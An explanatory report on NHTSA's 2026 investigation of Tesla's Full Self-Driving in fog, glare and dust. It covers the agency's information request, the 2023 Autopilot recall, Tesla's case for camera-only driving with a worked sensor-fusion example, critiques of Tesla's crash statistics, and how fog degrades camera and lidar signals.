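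Version 15 also introduced Reality View, a computer-generated picture of the surroundings on the car's screen. 极果's *特斯拉FSD V15再现神操作，能看穿浓雾，还原路况？* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina, says that the software divides each camera image into small cells, checks each one for fog, haze or glare, extracts what it can of the road, and generates a scene without the fog. The article cites no Tesla document for this explanation, and it advises drivers not to rely on the screen instead of watching the road.

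If the software checks visibility cell by cell, it could detect glare that covers only the lane ahead, which an average over the whole image might miss. In thick fog, a clear picture on the screen could give the driver false confidence. The display would be safer if it marked the areas the cameras could not see.

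## The July 2026 demand for documents and the possible outcomes

NHTSA announced the end of its phantom-braking case on July 2, 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The same day, Topka, the director of ODI, sent Tesla a letter with 24 numbered requests about FSD in poor visibility.

Tesla has to give NHTSA the original creation date, authors and history of changes for every document it hands over. Those details could show who at Tesla knew about a problem with the cameras, and when.

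### "Radar Saves Us"

During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". In its fourth request, NHTSA writes that the document "appears particularly relevant" to design changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of driving on cameras alone. The agency wants emails, meeting notes and work tickets that discuss why Tesla produced the document, the technical reports and safety assessments underlying it, and all related test records. Tesla must also explain how the document relates to any design change affecting the alleged defect.

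The document's contents are not public. Electrek acknowledged this, but argued that the document "almost certainly" contains an analysis by Tesla showing that radar catches situations cameras miss. If so, Electrek wrote, NHTSA would have evidence that Tesla knew about a safety gap and sold the cars anyway. Electrek's account is plausible, given reports that engineers warned Musk against removing radar.

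But the title would fit other documents. An engineer might have written the document to argue for keeping radar, without measuring anything. It might describe a few drives on which radar helped and leave out those on which radar made the car brake for no reason. Or Tesla might have used the radar in older cars to find moments when the cameras had missed something, and trained the detection system on them. That would explain why NHTSA links the document to changes in that system. The agency has presumably read the document, so its interest is better evidence of the document's importance than the title is.

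The most damaging document would be a dated record of a test in which Tesla ran the same drives with and without radar, in glare, fog or dust, and found that the cameras alone missed many more obstacles. But this would mainly show that radar helps the car detect obstacles. The test would be more directly relevant to the alleged defect if Tesla had also found that radar helped the software detect when the cameras were failing.

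NHTSA can find a defect without proving that Tesla knew about it. Tesla's knowledge matters more for the five-day deadline for filing a recall notice.

### How far FSD can see

NHTSA asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures relative speed in each. If Tesla has never measured these, it has to provide comparable test data or explain how much worse it expects the system to perform.

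The detection distance limits how fast a car can safely travel. The table shows the highest speed from which a car could stop before reaching a stationary obstacle, assuming the braking rate from the Rimrock example. In the middle column, FSD brakes by itself half a second after detecting the obstacle. In the last column, FSD only alerts the driver, who brakes 2.5 seconds later.

| Detection distance | FSD brakes by itself | FSD alerts the driver |
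|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 35 mph | 18 mph |
| 50 m | 52 mph | 32 mph |
| 100 m | 76 mph | 53 mph |
| 150 m | 95 mph | 71 mph |

Suppose Tesla reports that FSD detects a stopped car at 50 metres in fog. If FSD continues at 65 mph without alerting the driver, neither the software nor the driver could stop in time, which would be strong evidence of a defect. The short detection distance would matter much less if FSD slowed down or handed over control as soon as the fog appeared.

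A long detection distance would help Tesla. If FSD could reliably detect vehicles at 150 metres in the conditions of the nine crashes, poor visibility might not have caused them. Tesla would then need another explanation for why FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead, or never detected it, in some of the crashes.

The gap between detection and classification also matters. If the software detects a shape at 120 metres but doesn't brake until it identifies the shape as a car at 40 metres, it loses 80 metres in which it could have been slowing down. Tesla's figures will also mean little unless they include the density of the fog, so NHTSA asks for measurements such as the visibility range in each test.

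### How quickly FSD warns the driver

NHTSA wants the timings for recognition, alert and disengagement, which would show where any delay arises. It also wants to know how long before each crash the last visibility alert came.

The time between an alert and a crash is hard to interpret without knowing when the cameras' view deteriorated. If an alert came one second before impact but the sun had blinded the cameras only a second before that, the software reacted quickly but had little time to warn the driver. If the car had been in fog for 20 seconds, the same alert would be evidence that the detector doesn't work properly. Tesla's best defence for a crash like Rimrock may be that no detector could have given the driver enough warning. A log showing a long delay between the loss of visibility and the alert would weaken that defence.

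NHTSA also asks about any braking or steering by the car at or before disengagement, because a car that brakes as it hands over control gives the driver more time. If the alert comes at the same moment as disengagement, the driver is left to handle everything.

NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. If Tesla names one, such as airborne dust, it concedes that drivers in those conditions may get no warning. If it names none, it will have to explain the crashes in which, according to NHTSA, the software failed to detect the poor visibility.

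### Performance before and after 2021

In July 2023, during its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA asked Tesla how many cars had Tesla Vision, its camera-only system, according to Claims Journal's *US Agency Seeks Updated Responses from Tesla in Autopilot Probe* (2023). In July 2026, NHTSA asked for any tests in reduced visibility that Tesla ran before or after it switched to cameras alone in 2021, and for a description of each sensor's role in every version of the software from 2020 to 2026.

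The agency also asks Tesla to define "regressions", a term it says Tesla often uses in internal documents as a measure of performance. In software engineering, a regression is usually something that a new version does worse than an old one. NHTSA asks whether the definition has changed, since a company can reduce its count of regressions by defining them more narrowly.

If Tesla's tests showed that the camera-only cars detected fog and glare as reliably as the earlier cars did, the results would support its decision to drop radar. More missed obstacles or late alerts in the camera-only cars would count against it. If Tesla never ran such tests, it would have little evidence that the change was safe in the conditions NHTSA is investigating, though the lack of tests wouldn't prove a defect.

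A comparison across several years would still not isolate the effect of radar, because Tesla also changed its neural networks and computers. A 2026 camera-only car could outperform a 2020 car with radar even if adding radar would improve the 2026 car.

### Whether drivers are ready to take over

Several of NHTSA's requests concern the driver. Tesla must list every acceptable hand position and activity for the driver while FSD is driving. It must also list the forms of misuse it considered when designing the system, and assess whether customers understand what FSD can and cannot do in poor visibility.

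A study showing that ordinary owners noticed the silent yellow "FSD Degraded" alert and took over within two or three seconds would help Tesla. If many owners missed the alert, that would suggest the warning is inadequate even when the software detects the problem in time. NHTSA asks how Tesla recruited its study participants, presumably because employees or trained testers may react faster than typical customers.

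The Autopilot investigation shows why NHTSA looks beyond the alerts. NHTSA found that Autosteer resisted drivers' attempts to adjust the steering and then switched off, while the other makers' systems it tested let the driver steer and then resumed. It concluded that Tesla's design could discourage drivers from participating. A driver who has stopped participating needs an earlier warning, so the detector and the driver-monitoring system affect each other.

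### The 15 public statements

NHTSA also lists 15 public statements about FSD: one from Tesla's website, ten from its account on X and four from Musk's. For each, Tesla must say whether the statement matches what it designed the system to do, whether it matches what the system has done in tests or on the road, and whether it implies more automation than the system has. Tesla must also describe any steps to correct or clarify the statement.

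Two of the statements are about visibility. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", replying to a video a driver filmed inside the car. Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post that said it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Others are about the driver's attention. When a user asked whether it was possible to text while using FSD, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

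Marketing is relevant to a warning defect because it affects what drivers assume when they get no warning. Someone who believes that FSD can handle a whiteout will probably assume that the car can see in fog if no alert appears. NHTSA argued similarly that the name "Autopilot" suggests drivers are not in control and may lead them to trust the system too much. It noted that competitors tended to use words such as "assist" and "team".

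If Tesla tells NHTSA that its whiteout claim is accurate, it can't easily argue that drivers should know not to use FSD in thick snow or fog. Calling the claim inaccurate would mean admitting that it gave customers wrong information about visibility.

However, the posts can't explain the first four crashes. The long number in an X post's address encodes the time of posting, and the oldest of the 14 posts dates from October 2024, months after those crashes. In the newest, posted on March 29, 2026, eleven days after NHTSA upgraded the investigation, Tesla wrote that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions". The posts are therefore more useful as evidence of what Tesla tells current drivers than as an explanation for the Rimrock crash.

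### Deadlines and the position in December 2026

Tesla originally had until August 12, 2026, to answer. If it fails to respond promptly and fully, NHTSA can seek a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, capped at about $139.4 million for a related series of violations. A single violation would take almost 14 years to reach that maximum, so the fine becomes large only if NHTSA counts many violations. The agency can also ask a court to order Tesla to respond. These penalties are for failing to answer, separate from any finding of a defect.

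On August 5, Tesla asked for six more weeks on eight of the requests, saying that it needed the time to find and compile the material. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records that the agency agreed the next day and moved the deadline for those requests to September 23. The extension covered:

- "Radar Saves Us"
- regressions and the tests before and after 2021
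- direct photon counting
- the data on individual crashes
- Tesla's studies of the alleged defect
- its changes to the software
- driver engagement and alerts
- efforts to reduce false braking

The other 16 answers, including those on detection distances, reaction times and the public statements, were still due on August 12. Such extensions are not unusual. NHTSA also granted Tesla one in the separate case about traffic violations, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026).

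Both deadlines had passed by early December 2026, but NHTSA does not appear to have published any of Tesla's answers. The engineering analysis was apparently still open, with no recall.

Much of the material may stay secret. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), dated nine days before the upgrade, Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold marked information about eight reported crashes. A federal judge has since sided partly with Tesla in a lawsuit the Washington Post brought to get crash records under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), the judge found that the hardware and software versions and the written accounts of crashes were confidential because releasing them would cause competitive harm.

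NHTSA did not convince the judge that releasing data on the "operational design domain" (the conditions in which a system is meant to work) would cause the same harm. If that data becomes public, it may show whether Tesla considered a car to be within those conditions when it crashed in fog or glare.

NHTSA has no fixed date for a decision. Fortune (2022) reported that the agency usually decides within a year of starting an engineering analysis, which would mean by March 2027. The Autopilot investigation took longer, with Tesla filing its recall 18 months after the engineering analysis began. A similar pace here would lead to a decision in September 2027.

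### The 2023 Autopilot recall

The Autopilot case is the closest precedent because it also concerned a Level 2 Tesla system that might not give drivers enough support. It began in August 2021 with 11 crashes involving stationary emergency vehicles. By the end, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes and judged 467 of them relevant. These included the 211 frontal collisions, 145 crashes in which a car left a slippery road, and 111 in which the driver had inadvertently switched off Autosteer. The agency found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

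The low-visibility investigation could grow in the same way, since its nine crashes are only slightly fewer than the number that started the Autopilot investigation. NHTSA did not count 75 crashes involving FSD Beta, one of them fatal, among the 467, so the Autopilot findings did not resolve whether FSD was safe.

Tesla decided to recall 2,031,220 cars on December 5, 2023, without an order from NHTSA. The agency had presented its tentative conclusions to the company in meetings from October 16 to December 4. Tesla wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that it did not agree with the agency's analysis but wanted to resolve the investigation. It could settle the FSD case in the same way, without accepting that its cameras or warnings are defective.

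NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the remedy, a software update with five parts. Tesla made the attention alerts larger and moved them higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y. It made the attention checks stricter near traffic controls off the highway, and added monitoring just after a driver turns Autopilot on. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings could lose Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added an optional setting that makes it clearer when steering assistance has switched off.

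Tesla's update had fixed about 90 percent of the recalled cars by the first quarterly report in May 2024, and 98.8 percent (2,007,492 cars) by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). A recall that required workshop visits would almost certainly have taken longer.

It is less clear whether the update worked. The agency opened another investigation to check the remedy on April 25, 2024, the same day it closed the Autopilot investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives several reasons for the new investigation, including 20 crashes, nine of them frontal collisions, in cars that already had the update. Without the cars' mileage, these crashes can't show whether the update reduced the crash rate, but all three types of crash still occurred in updated cars.

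In its own tests with the camera covered (presumably the one in the cabin that watches the driver), NHTSA could not find any difference between updated and older cars in when the warnings began. Drivers of cars already on the road also had to turn on the optional setting themselves, and could turn it off while driving. The query was apparently still open in December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began.

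This suggests that NHTSA should test a proposed FSD remedy in actual fog and glare before accepting it, and check whether drivers can dismiss the new alerts or turn them off.

### How the case could end

NHTSA could close the case without requiring anything of Tesla. It ended the phantom-braking investigation because it judged the hazard to be low, but that argument would be hard to make here because a pedestrian has died. NHTSA could more plausibly close the case on the grounds that Tesla has already fixed the problem. *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates* (Goytia, 2026) reported that NHTSA ended the Smart Summon case after deciding that Tesla's software changes were sufficient. Tesla would need to show that its current detection system works much better than the 2024 update, which Tesla estimated might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

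If NHTSA is not satisfied, the most likely outcome is a software recall, which would address the alleged defect and which Tesla could deliver over the air. Tesla used a remote update for a 2025 recall of about 376,000 cars with a power-steering fault, and NHTSA closed its engineering analysis of that fault in June 2026, according to Quartz (2026). For FSD, the remedy could include a better detector, earlier alerts and the return of the chime. Older cars may be harder to fix, since NHTSA does not yet know which ones can run the updated detection system.

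A software recall could also restrict where and when drivers use FSD. The software might prevent FSD from starting in fog, limit the car's speed, or return control to the driver before the car enters a dust storm. Tesla already had some controls of this kind in 2023, when it told the agency that Autosteer might restrict the car's speed in poor conditions. But a restriction that relies on the cameras to detect fog will fail whenever they miss it. Weather reports and the sun's position could help identify only some of the conditions the cameras miss.

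Restrictions would reduce FSD's appeal, so Tesla might prefer to tell drivers more clearly when not to use the system. The Autopilot crashes suggest that instructions alone may not be enough. NHTSA found that drivers had used Autopilot on slippery roads despite Tesla's recommendations, and the system did not prevent this.

Hardware changes are the least likely outcome. NHTSA has not asked Tesla to install radar or lidar, and before doing so it would need evidence that software cannot detect reliably enough when the cameras' visibility is poor. Adding a sensor to 3.2 million cars would cost $1.6 billion, assuming $500 per car for parts and labour, and Tesla would then have to retrain FSD to use it. If software could not fix some cars, Tesla could replace their cameras and computers or block FSD on them in poor visibility. Blocking FSD would be much cheaper, but would leave owners with less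 than they paid for.

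## Tesla's argument for driving on cameras alone

Tesla maintains that adding the sensors it has left out would not make its cars safer, and that the radar it once installed made them worse. According to Electrek, Elon Musk has called lidar "a fool's errand" and said that anyone relying on it is "doomed". Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, made a more detailed case when he explained the removal of radar at a computer-vision conference in June 2021.

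### People drive by sight

People drive with eyes and a brain, and engineers design roads, signs and signals for human drivers. Tesla argues that cameras and a neural network can do the work of eyes and a brain, so in principle a car needs nothing else. Karpathy said the open question was whether an artificial network could judge depth and speed from video as people do. Tesla's internal answer was "an unequivocal yes", according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021).

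This argument has merit. Human drivers also judge highway distances mainly from clues in the scene, because their eyes are too close together for comparing the two views to help much. Many crashes happen because the driver wasn't looking, while a Tesla has eight cameras covering every direction and software that doesn't get tired or look at a phone. A car that saw only as well as a person but never stopped paying attention could be much safer than a human driver.

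Inferring distance from images can still produce errors that measuring it would avoid. An adult 50 metres away can look much like a child at 25 metres, as Leaf Jiang pointed out in IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*. Although Jiang runs a company that sells a rival camera system, which triangulates distance from widely spaced cameras, the example is sound.

A bigger weakness in Tesla's argument is that human driving shows that eyes are enough only when people can see clearly. In thick fog or glare from a low sun, people slow down, stop or crash. At Rimrock, glare contributed to a collision between human drivers before the Tesla arrived.

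Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of Alphabet's driverless-taxi company Waymo, accepts part of Tesla's argument. He said in 2026 that cameras alone were "a very reasonable way to go" for roughly matching human performance or building an assistance product, according to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. But for a car meant to drive itself far more safely than a person, he said, weak sensing leads to "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". Waymo has an interest in this view because it sells an alternative to Tesla's camera-only system.

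FSD is a driver-assistance product, so Dolgov's concession applies to it as long as drivers get enough warning to take over when the cameras fail.

Musk also seems to hold driverless cars to a higher standard than human drivers. In October 2026 he said that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin stop at 11 p.m. mainly because it is hard to avoid pets that are difficult to see, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark" (Lambert, 2026, *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*). People run over pets at night too. If Tesla wants to do better than human drivers, the fact that people drive by sight doesn't show that cameras will be enough.

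### When sensors disagree

In August 2025 Musk wrote on X that lidar and radar reduce safety because of "sensor contention". He asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He wrote that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety, and that contention was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways. Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025) reproduces the post.

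Waymo was already testing driverless cars on freeways with its employees, and in November 2025 it began offering freeway rides to some customers, according to *Waymo is proving Elon Musk wrong* (2025). The cars had five lidars, six radars and 29 cameras. Disagreement between sensors evidently doesn't prevent highway driving, although this doesn't prove that the extra sensors make driving safer.

Karpathy had offered stronger evidence in 2021, using recordings from Tesla's own cars. A set of notes on the talk, *Tesla Vision*, describes several cases:

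- When the car ahead braked very hard, the radar lost track of it and picked it up again, which disrupted the Tesla's own braking.
- Radar echoes from bridges made cars slow down for no reason.
- A manhole cover could return a stronger signal than the car in front and set off emergency braking.
- The old software, which combined cameras and radar, picked up a stationary vehicle at 110 metres. The new camera-only network began slowing the car at 180 metres.

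The last difference is large, because stopping from 65 mph within 110 metres takes a steady deceleration of 3.8 metres per second squared, while stopping within 180 metres takes only 2.3. The higher figure is more than half the rate of the emergency braking in the Rimrock example. Karpathy also said that the camera-only network had higher precision (the share of detections that are real) and recall (the share of real objects that the software detects) than the old system, according to Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21*.

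But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of radar, because Tesla had also replaced its old software with a network trained on far more data. The old system also had cameras, so its late detection of the stationary vehicle must be partly a failure of its camera software.

### A worked example of sensor fusion

Musk's question has a mathematical answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a camera misses 10 percent of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of clear-road situations, while a radar misses 20 percent and raises a false alarm in 5 percent. Assume also that the two sensors' errors are independent.

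If the car brakes when either sensor reports a hazard, it misses 2 percent of hazards (0.10 × 0.20) and brakes falsely in about 6 percent of clear-road situations (1 − 0.99 × 0.95). If it brakes only when both sensors report one, it misses 28 percent of hazards (1 − 0.90 × 0.80) and brakes falsely in 0.05 percent of clear-road situations (0.01 × 0.05).

Musk is right that extra sensors can make a car less safe. If the camera and radar must agree that there is a hazard, the car misses nearly three times as many hazards as it would with the camera alone.

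However, the software can combine the two sensors' evidence instead of choosing between them. In probabilistic fusion, each sensor supplies a score for how strongly its data suggest a hazard, and the software adds the scores, giving more weight to the more reliable sensor. Suppose each score varies randomly along a bell curve, with the same spread whether or not there is a hazard. The error rates above then imply that a hazard raises the camera's average score by 3.6 standard deviations and the radar's by 2.5. With the best weights, a hazard raises the average combined score by the square root of 3.6² + 2.5², or about 4.4 standard deviations. The software can then use any cutoff on the combined score to decide whether there is a hazard.

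| When the car brakes | Hazards missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Camera reports a hazard | 10% | 1% |
| Radar reports a hazard | 20% | 5% |
| Either reports a hazard | 2% | 6% |
| Both report a hazard | 28% | 0.05% |
| Weighted sum passes a medium cutoff | 2% | 1% |
| Weighted sum passes a high cutoff | 14% | 0.05% |

With the medium cutoff, fusion misses as few hazards as the "either" rule but has about a sixth of the false alarms. With the high cutoff, it has as few false alarms as the "both" rule and misses half as many hazards. Fusion does better because it uses the strength of each sensor's evidence, which a yes-or-no report leaves out. Two faint signals from the same spot can together justify braking, and a clear picture of an empty road can outweigh a weak echo from a manhole cover.

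Fusion works similarly for distances. If a camera estimates 100 metres with a typical error of 10, and a radar measures 92 metres with a typical error of 1, the software weights each by one over the square of its error and gets a combined estimate of 92.1 metres. Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur whose reply to Musk Electrek published, argued that, in general, fusion gives a better estimate than any one sensor can. Phones do something similar. According to the blog post *Data fusion* (2021), they use motion readings from a gyroscope to help stitch panorama photos together.

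Taking a weighted average of the radar and camera distances only works if both sensors are measuring the same object. If the radar is measuring a bridge and the camera a car, the average is meaningless. Matching radar echoes to objects in the camera image is the hard part of fusion, and many of Tesla's problems with its old radar probably came from this step.

### When fusion fails

The calculation also assumes that the sensors fail independently, but a small object low on the road may be hard for both a camera and a radar to detect. If the random variations in the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the best possible weighting still misses 8.6 percent of hazards at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, barely better than the 10 percent missed by the camera alone.

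Poor calibration can be just as harmful. In the example, a radar detection multiplies the odds of a hazard by 0.80/0.05, or 16. A camera that detects nothing multiplies them by 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1. Together, the two readings multiply the odds by only about 1.6, so it is reasonable for the software to discount the radar echo.

If glare makes the camera miss 90 percent of hazards, a report of no hazard should multiply the odds by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.9, and the combined figure should be 14.5. Software that doesn't detect the glare will keep using 0.1 and may keep driving towards the obstacle.

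A car with radar would therefore still need a good way to detect when its cameras are blinded, though disagreements between the radar and the cameras could help.

### Does radar add more noise than signal?

Karpathy said that Tesla's camera network had become a hundred times better than the radar, which was "starting to contribute noise". Musk made a similar argument privately in 2021. If "a hundred times better" means that the camera's squared error is a hundred times smaller, the radar should get about 1 percent of the weight when the two estimates are combined. It would then do little harm or good, and Tesla could reasonably decide that it wasn't worth the engineering effort.

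That reasoning works for average conditions. In fog or glare, the camera's error may grow enormously while the radar's hardly changes, so the system should give the radar more weight. Radar may be the only useful sensor in a dust storm, even if it adds almost nothing on a clear afternoon.

Tesla's engineers also kept using radar data after removing radar from new cars, to check the labels on the videos that trained the camera network. Karpathy said that software working offline has the benefit of hindsight and can do a much better job of "calmly fusing" the data. Radar evidently provided useful information, though Tesla found it hard to extract in a moving car.

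In the same 2021 messages, Musk conceded that high-resolution radar would improve on cameras alone. Electrek reports that all six radars on Waymo's cars are high-definition units. Musk has not publicly explained why his concession would no longer apply.

Musk also objects that snow, rain and dust scatter lidar's pulses. But he wrote in 2025 that lidar has a role in some circumstances, and that he had overseen the development of a lidar system to help SpaceX's Dragon capsule dock with the International Space Station.

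### The end-to-end network

Tesla's more recent argument is more about AI than radar. FSD now uses an end-to-end network, which turns camera video into a driving path without separate hand-written rules for each step. Tesla's *Article 39* dossier describes a network that learns by imitating good human driving and chooses a path by "continuous probabilistic optimization". For more detail, the dossier refers European regulators to a 2025 talk by Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, at the International Conference on Computer Vision.

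In another talk, at the ScaledML conference on January 29, 2026, Elluswamy presented self-driving as an AI problem rather than a sensor problem, according to Crypto News Navigator. The Rimrock crash provides some support for this view, because radar would not have helped the Tesla interpret the flashing hazard lights beside the road.

Even better AI, though, can't recover the outline of a car from pixels saturated by sunlight. It can learn to slow down when the cameras are blinded, as careful drivers do. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads onboard engineering at Waymo, considers lidar and radar important to safety "under all conditions" (Mathews, 2025, *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*).

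End-to-end training also weakens the argument that radar should be left out because it can conflict with the cameras. With hand-written software, a programmer has to decide what happens when the two disagree. A network trained on both could learn to ignore radar echoes from bridges and to rely on radar in fog. Training it would require a large number of recordings that include radar data, which most of the cars Tesla now sells can't supply.

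Learning by imitation has a related limit. Suppose a driver sees a stopped truck through the glare and brakes, but the camera image is saturated. The recording then shows braking for no visible reason, and the network can't learn to detect the truck from that image.

### Cheap cameras, a large fleet and fewer parts

Kilian Weinberger, a computer-vision researcher at Cornell University, told IEEE Spectrum in 2021 that cameras are "dirt cheap compared to lidar". Tesla can therefore put them in every car, and its customers can supply more training data than a company with a few hundred expensive test cars can collect. In April 2026, Elluswamy said the fleet had driven close to 10 billion miles on FSD, according to the earnings-call transcript published by Alvarez.

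In his talk, Karpathy described how Tesla uses its fleet. For the first camera-only system, Tesla's engineers collected a million ten-second videos containing six billion labelled objects. They ran the new network in customers' cars without letting it control them, compared its output with the old software, the radar and the driver's actions, and used the mistakes to improve the training data. They repeated this seven times.

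A million ten-second videos are only about 116 days of footage, so choosing the right clips mattered more than the size of the fleet. Tesla used more than 200 "triggers" to find them, including a mismatch between camera and radar readings. Musk regards such mismatches as a danger, but they helped Tesla find its cameras' mistakes.

More data also brings diminishing returns, because some situations are too rare to train for, as Weinberger said. Marc Pollefeys of ETH Zurich, who has worked on camera-based driving, told IEEE Spectrum that "making 10 times fewer mistakes is a gigantic effort". He added that three different sensors would almost never make the same mistake at once. That is true only to the extent that their errors are independent.

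Tesla may also overlook problems that its fleet has recorded. A former employee told Reuters (2026) that a project on sunlight obscuring the cameras began after a social media video showed light reflecting off a passenger's watch, blinding a camera and shutting FSD down. If that account is right, Tesla started the work in response to public attention rather than its own data.

The price argument is much stronger against lidar than against radar. Tesla put a radar in every car for years and still built a large fleet.

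Karpathy also argued that lidar ties a company to detailed maps that are too expensive to maintain, whereas a general vision system could work "anywhere on earth". However, a car can use lidar to detect obstacles without a stored map. Tesla itself has moved towards maps. Former employees told Reuters that it spent months filming and labelling the streets of its Austin robotaxi zone before the service began. *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company is now building its own maps to fix problems with speed limits and parking.

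Leaving out radar also saves production time and makes the system less complex, according to Torque News' *Tesla Vision Puts It in the Pole Position for Full Self-Driving*. A car with fewer kinds of sensor needs fewer suppliers and less calibration. Simpler software may also have fewer bugs, which makes it safer. In 2021, about 20 people were training Tesla's networks full-time, and working on radar would have left them less time for cameras. However, all eight cameras have the same weaknesses. If one breaks, others may cover part of its view, but fog affects all of them at once.

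### Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla also argues that cameras must be good enough because cars using FSD rarely crash. According to Electrek, Tesla's safety page in 2026 listed one major collision per 5.3 million miles on FSD and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, an eightfold difference. The FSD figure is based on 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

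In May 2026, Reuters published an examination of Tesla's method. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed the method considered the statistics misleading marketing. The largest problem was that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag went off, but compared them with a federal estimate of all crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, including many too mild to set off an airbag.

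Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both Teslas and the vehicles they were compared with. His correction reduced the tenfold advantage Tesla had claimed earlier, which also included Autopilot, to about threefold. If the same correction applied to the current eightfold figure, it would fall to less than threefold.

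Other differences also favour Tesla. Its cars are 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 years for all US vehicles, and newer cars of every make have better safety equipment. Drivers use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. They can also switch it off when traffic looks difficult, and if they take over in time to prevent a crash, the result counts in FSD's favour.

Tesla also counts a crash toward its FSD total only if FSD was on at impact or within the previous five seconds. If a driver took control six seconds before hitting something in fog, the crash would not be counted. In their June 2026 letter, released by Senator Markey's office, Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated this cutoff and whether it had independently checked Tesla's safety claims. NHTSA had told Reuters to take questions about those claims to the Federal Trade Commission.

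Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called the report "marketing puffery" in *New Tesla FSD safety data*. Tesla also showed its figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands, according to *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026).

Tesla did not respond to detailed questions from Reuters. On its website, it defends its method by saying that tow-away crashes are the closest federal match to its own major collisions, because about 72 percent of crashes in a broader federal database involve only property damage. This explains why Tesla chose the tow-away database, but not why it didn't count only crashes in which airbags deployed, which Reuters says the same database records. Tesla admits that limitations in the data could make the US average too high or too low.

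Tesla puts more weight on a comparison within its own fleet, which is much better evidence. In *Article 39*, it reports that cars on FSD had 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions, depending on road type, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Comparing Teslas with Teslas on the same kinds of road removes the mismatch in crash types and much of the difference in age and road mix. The result suggests that a driver with FSD may well crash less often than a driver without it.

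Tesla acknowledges that the comparison doesn't account for traffic, weather or lighting, and that drivers' choices about when to use FSD could bias it. It also measures the driver and the software together, and doesn't compare camera-only cars with cars that use radar.

Even a fair average would reveal little about safety in glare or fog, because so few miles involve them. Suppose 1 percent of the 4.4 billion miles, or 44 million, were in poor visibility, and cars on FSD crashed ten times as often per mile there as they did overall. Those miles would account for 83 of the 830 collisions, or one per 530,000 miles, which is worse than Tesla's figure for the average US driver in all conditions. If FSD had avoided all 83, the overall figure would have improved only from 5.3 million to 5.9 million miles per collision.

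Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities are more relevant evidence, since Tesla sorts them by weather and time of day. Tesla reports no safety-critical events in more than 230,000 tests. But each test covers only one encounter with a feature such as a traffic light, crosswalk or roundabout, so the total doesn't show how far away FSD can detect a stopped car in fog.

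## How cameras, lidar and radar perform in glare, fog and dust

Fog degrades lidar even more than cameras. Low sun can blind a camera but has little effect on lidar. Radar works almost normally in fog, dust and glare, but gives a coarse picture of the road even in clear air.

### Fog

Fog droplets reduce contrast by scattering some of the light from a distant car away from the camera and scattering daylight from elsewhere into it. In uniform fog, the share of contrast left at distance *d* is e^(−β*d*), where β is larger for denser fog. A common definition of visibility, *V*, is the distance at which only 2 percent of the contrast is left, which makes *V* about 3.9/β.

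A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, so the share of its light that survives is e^(−2β*d*), where *d* is the distance to the object and β is the fog's extinction coefficient. If visibility is 100 metres, β is 0.039 per metre. For a car 50 metres away, the camera keeps about 14 percent of the contrast, but only about 2 percent of the lidar's light survives. The pulse also weakens because it spreads out as it travels, which happens in clear air too.

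The table gives these figures for other fog densities and for 133 metres, the distance a driver needed to stop from 65 mph in the Rimrock example.

| Visibility | Camera contrast left at 50 m | Lidar light left at 50 m | Camera contrast left at 133 m | Lidar light left at 133 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 2% | 0.04% | 0.003% | Almost none |
| 100 m | 14% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.003% |
| 200 m | 38% | 14% | 7% | 0.6% |

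Lidar can detect nearby objects even when fog blocks most of its light, because at short range it receives more light than it needs. Suppose a lidar can just detect a car at 200 metres in clear air. The light returning from a large surface falls with the square of the distance, so at *R* metres in fog the signal is (200/*R*)² × e^(−2β*R*) times the minimum the lidar needs. The lidar would therefore detect the car up to 41 metres away when visibility is 100 metres, and up to 26 metres away when visibility is 50 metres.

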